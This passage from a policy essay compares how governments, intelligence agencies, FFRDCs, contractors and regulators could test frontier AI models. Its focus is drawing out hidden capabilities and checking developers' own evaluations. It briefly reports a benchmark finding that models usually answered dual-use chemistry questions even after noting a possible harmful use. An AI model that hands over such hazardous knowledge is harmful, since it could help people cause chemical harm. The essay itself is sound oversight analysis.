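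A civilian institute has little first-hand knowledge of attackers, so AISI gets it from people who have it. The New York Times reports that some of its staff come from British intelligence agencies, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helped it repair its testing environment after the July incident. GCHQ can therefore influence AISI without controlling it. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the institute's directors by the time they wrote to the prime minister in late November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

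### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

In June 2026 the Trump administration told the American center, then called CAISI, to pause its public reports on models while officials put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal. Assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July. But in August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's own AI plan, the center was supposed to study those subjects and publish evaluations as appropriate.

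The halt seems to apply mainly to test results, since the center still released its draft on measurement methods in November.

Over the same period, the White House gained more control of the center. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three senior staff the administration planned to move to the White House would report to them, according to the account Reuters relayed in October.

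According to the Associated Press story on ABC News, critics worry that the White House might politicise the center's decisions, and that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The center's new informal reporting line to the White House makes such interference harder to detect, because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. No evidence has emerged that anyone altered a result, but the public can't check while the results stay unpublished.

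The counterargument is that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It lacked influence before. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's most advanced models only days before the government blocked foreign access to them in June, and that its evaluations had little effect on the decision.

The center's annual allocation was still $10 million in November, about seven months after Lutnick's invitation, so closeness had not yet led to a larger regular budget. Outsiders can't tell whether it had given the center influence.

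Britain's experience suggests that an institute can work closely with political leaders and still publish. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Ministers have let AISI publish, though they could probably stop it, since AISI belongs to a government department. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making AISI an independent, non-regulatory body at arm's length from ministers. A law could also require the institute to publish a summary of each test by a fixed date unless a named official gave written reasons for withholding it.

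### The NSA as examiner

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both helps set the hacking threshold and applies it. This objection matters most for models that the agency wrongly clears. A developer whose model is wrongly judged to be above the threshold faces a full review and has good reason to complain. But if the NSA wrongly judges a model to be below it, perhaps because its staff elicited too little of the model's capability, the developer is happy with the result and nobody else has seen the test.

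The arrangement has advantages. NSA hackers know from their own operations which parts of an attack are hard, and developers can't train their models on a benchmark they have never seen. A single decision-maker can also act quickly. The officials the director must consult all serve the same administration, but the order also provides for sharing the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the NSA could let outsiders check some of its work.

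### Laboratories and FFRDCs

The Federation's remedy is for the Defense Department to appoint FFRDCs as independent assessors. It names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

Government agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement would follow FedRAMP, the American scheme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product before officials authorise it.

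These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Their employees aren't civil servants, which could make it easier to pay model trainers. The Federation points to their past projects in AI and cybersecurity, but these don't show that the centres can fine-tune the largest models.

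FFRDCs would be less independent of the government than of the companies. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors, and the four centres already work with the agencies whose judgement they would check. The assessors could probably catch a technical mistake, but might find it harder to resist a sponsor who wanted a particular answer. The extra step also takes time. A week spent handing over and discussing the results would use up almost a quarter of a 30-day review. The assessors could avoid most of the delay by testing alongside the NSA and comparing results at the end.

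A larger change would be to move the American center out of the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered putting it in the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department runs national laboratories and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the department's nuclear weapons agency to test whether models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. A company can't fully judge this without classified information. Moving the center to the War Department, as the administration calls the Defense Department, would bring it closer to people who know how attackers work, but also to people who want to use what it finds.

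### Contractors and non-profits

In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts selected the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question.

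The government chose the subject and Scale supplied much of the testing expertise, which is a sensible division of work. Keeping the questions private should also stop developers from training on them. Even with good questions, an evaluator still has to do the elicitation, which means finding out whether a model that scores 50% could score 80% with better tools or fine-tuning.

Scale has a commercial interest in presenting benchmarks as what the government most needs, because it sells testing services. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" for other subjects. Meta, which builds frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. CAISI can limit these conflicts by running the benchmark itself and having someone unconnected to either company check the marking.

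A contractor can also develop a conflict of interest after a contract begins. In January, the consulting firm Accenture bought Faculty, a British AI company that had done projects with AISI, according to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later partnered with Accenture to create an evaluation practice. A government contract should therefore require the contractor to disclose new owners and clients, and let the government end the work if any of them create a conflict.

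Non-profits avoid some commercial pressures, but developers still control the terms when they invite an evaluator in. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely decide what outsiders test, who pays and what becomes public. They also warn that the small pool of evaluators overlaps heavily with the companies' staff, so both may share ideas about which risks matter. As one remedy, they propose paying evaluators from a common fund instead of having each company pay its own.

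American states have started to create rules for this market. California's SB 813 lets organisations apply for official recognition as independent verifiers, but doesn't require developers to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require an assessment every six months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a company could release two or three models between six-monthly assessments and about five between annual ones, so audits on a fixed timetable can't replace tests of each important model.

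### Checking the developer's own tests

A regulator could let developers do the elicitation and then check how well they did it. Developers have the best tools for their own models and can start testing months before anyone else, so this approach avoids a lot of duplication. Many governments already rely on developers' tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found self-assessment in 90 of 136 legal and policy provisions, while only 30 allowed an independent third party to do the assessment.

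The regulator could do the following:

1. Require the developer to record its planned tests, scaffolds and token budgets before it starts.
2. Read a random sample of failed runs and count how many failed for spurious reasons.
3. Repeat a few important tests, using at least one method that the developer didn't try.
4. Give the developer's testers a model with a known hidden ability and see whether they find it.

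If 30 of 200 sampled failures turned out to be spurious, the true share would probably be between 10% and 21%, which is enough to show that the developer's score is too low. One person could read 200 transcripts of 10,000 words each in about 133 hours, or less than four working weeks. Several readers could finish them within a 30-day review.

Reading transcripts can't reveal an ability that a better method would have brought out, so the regulator would still need a few people skilled at elicitation. It would also need the power to see the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company can't improve its result by withholding material.

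*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a European body that would audit evaluations by developers, outside testers and the EU AI Office itself. The proposal models the oversight of outside testers on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Auditing the AI Office's own tests is a useful addition, because government evaluators can also fail to draw out a model's full capabilities.

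Britain has no such check. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. It adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the government's assessment differs from the company's. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A separate regulator could use AISI's findings without AISI having to punish companies itself, which would help preserve the frank conversations that elicitation depends on.

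### Secret, open or split

The case for secret testing is that tests of what a state attacker could do with a model are most realistic when they use that attacker's tools. An intelligence agency can give a model undisclosed software flaws and tasks based on real operations, then compare its performance with that of working hackers. Publishing those tasks would help criminals and let developers train their models on them. On this view, the government must do without outside scrutiny of the most dangerous tests.

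The case for open testing is that evaluators often make mistakes they don't notice. Princeton's published result for Claude Opus 4.5 was far too low, and the team found out only because an outside researcher tried another scaffold. If the first result had been secret, officials might still believe it. Publishing also attracts academics, gives allies methods they can reuse, and makes it harder for ministers to suppress a finding. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't publish everything, at least not immediately, though it also finds that governments publish few of their assessments.

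A split model tries to combine the two. A civilian institute develops scaffolds, fine-tuning methods and unclassified tasks, and publishes as much as it safely can. A unit with security clearances then runs the same methods on classified computers, adding secret tools and tasks. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued for something similar in a June letter asking the White House to let the NSA and the American center work together and to let the center publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

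The split would also let a government measure how much secret assets add to a model's performance. Suppose the civilian institute gets a model to complete 40% of a set of unclassified hacking tasks, and the cleared unit reaches 55% on the same tasks with its secret tools. When the institute tests similar models, it could then use 15 percentage points as a first estimate of the margin to add for state attackers. The unit would have to repeat the comparison regularly, because a new model might gain more or less from the same tools.

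Clearance rules could easily weaken this arrangement. If the institute's best model trainers can't enter the classified facility, the cleared unit will have secret tools but will be poor at eliciting what models can do. If the unit's staff can't describe a failure to anyone outside, the institute can't fix the scaffold. A few people therefore need clearance and need to work regularly in both places. The two bodies should also report to different ministers, so that the agency that wants to use a hacking method can't decide alone whether the institute publishes a warning about it.

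The split model seems the best of the three, provided the civilian half has enough money and legal protection. Without them, the cleared unit would end up doing most of the testing with little outside scrutiny.

### Which claims have evidence behind them

Intelligence agencies have kept technical staff despite their secrecy, but secrecy has not kept their tools safe. AISI has recruited specialists and published regularly as a civilian institute, but the American center shows that the same design can fail when an institute has little money and politicians intervene.

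The NSA has published no results on eliciting abilities from AI models, so outsiders can't tell whether it is good at this. FFRDCs have long histories of technical work for the government, but no record of reviewing frontier models under the executive order. Only parts of the split model exist, such as AISI's work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the American center's agreements to test in classified settings with other agencies. It is too early to know whether mandatory audits will uncover abilities that developers miss.

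Governments could compare teams from an institute, an intelligence agency, an FFRDC and a contractor by giving them the same models with hidden abilities. The comparison would need a fairly large set of abilities. If one team found nine of ten and another found five, a difference at least that large would occur about 14% of the time even if the teams were equally good. If they found 18 and 10 out of 20, the probability would be about 1%. The teams could also share their failed attempts afterwards, which would help the weaker ones improve.

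### Whether allies should divide the work

If each of the ten founding members of the international network built its own safe testing environment, they would need a total of 110 to 150 engineers before anyone began elicitation. Ten 30-day reviews would take a developer 300 days if done one after another, while doing them all at once would create more accounts for thieves to target. CEPA warns that companies could also face overlapping and inconsistent testing rules.

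Allies already share some work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes use UK AISI's Inspect software. UK AISI also tested Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart. Allies could also divide up the development of tasks, with one country building hacking ranges and another designing biology tests. Some governments divide work internally too. In Canada, one body runs academic research programmes and another does research that the government directs.

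Depending on allies is risky, however. Bradley described Britain's testing partnership with the US as "very robust" because of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but the interruption in September counts against that view. A parliamentary committee had warned in July that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

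Some duplication is also valuable. If two teams each have an independent 80% chance of finding a dangerous ability, there is a 96% chance that at least one will find it. The gain is smaller if both use the same scaffold and make the same mistakes. Allies should therefore share software and unclassified tasks, but at least two teams should elicit the most dangerous abilities separately and compare results only when all have finished.

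Smaller countries need a team of a few people, not a complete copy of AISI. The team should be able to run and fine-tune open-weight models on computers its own government controls, because no ally can cut off that kind of testing. It could also repeat part of an ally's test before its government relied on the result. Most countries will have to depend on a partner for testing closed models and for tests with classified tools. They would be safer with agreements that state how quickly the partner must share a dangerous finding, even if it can't share the method.
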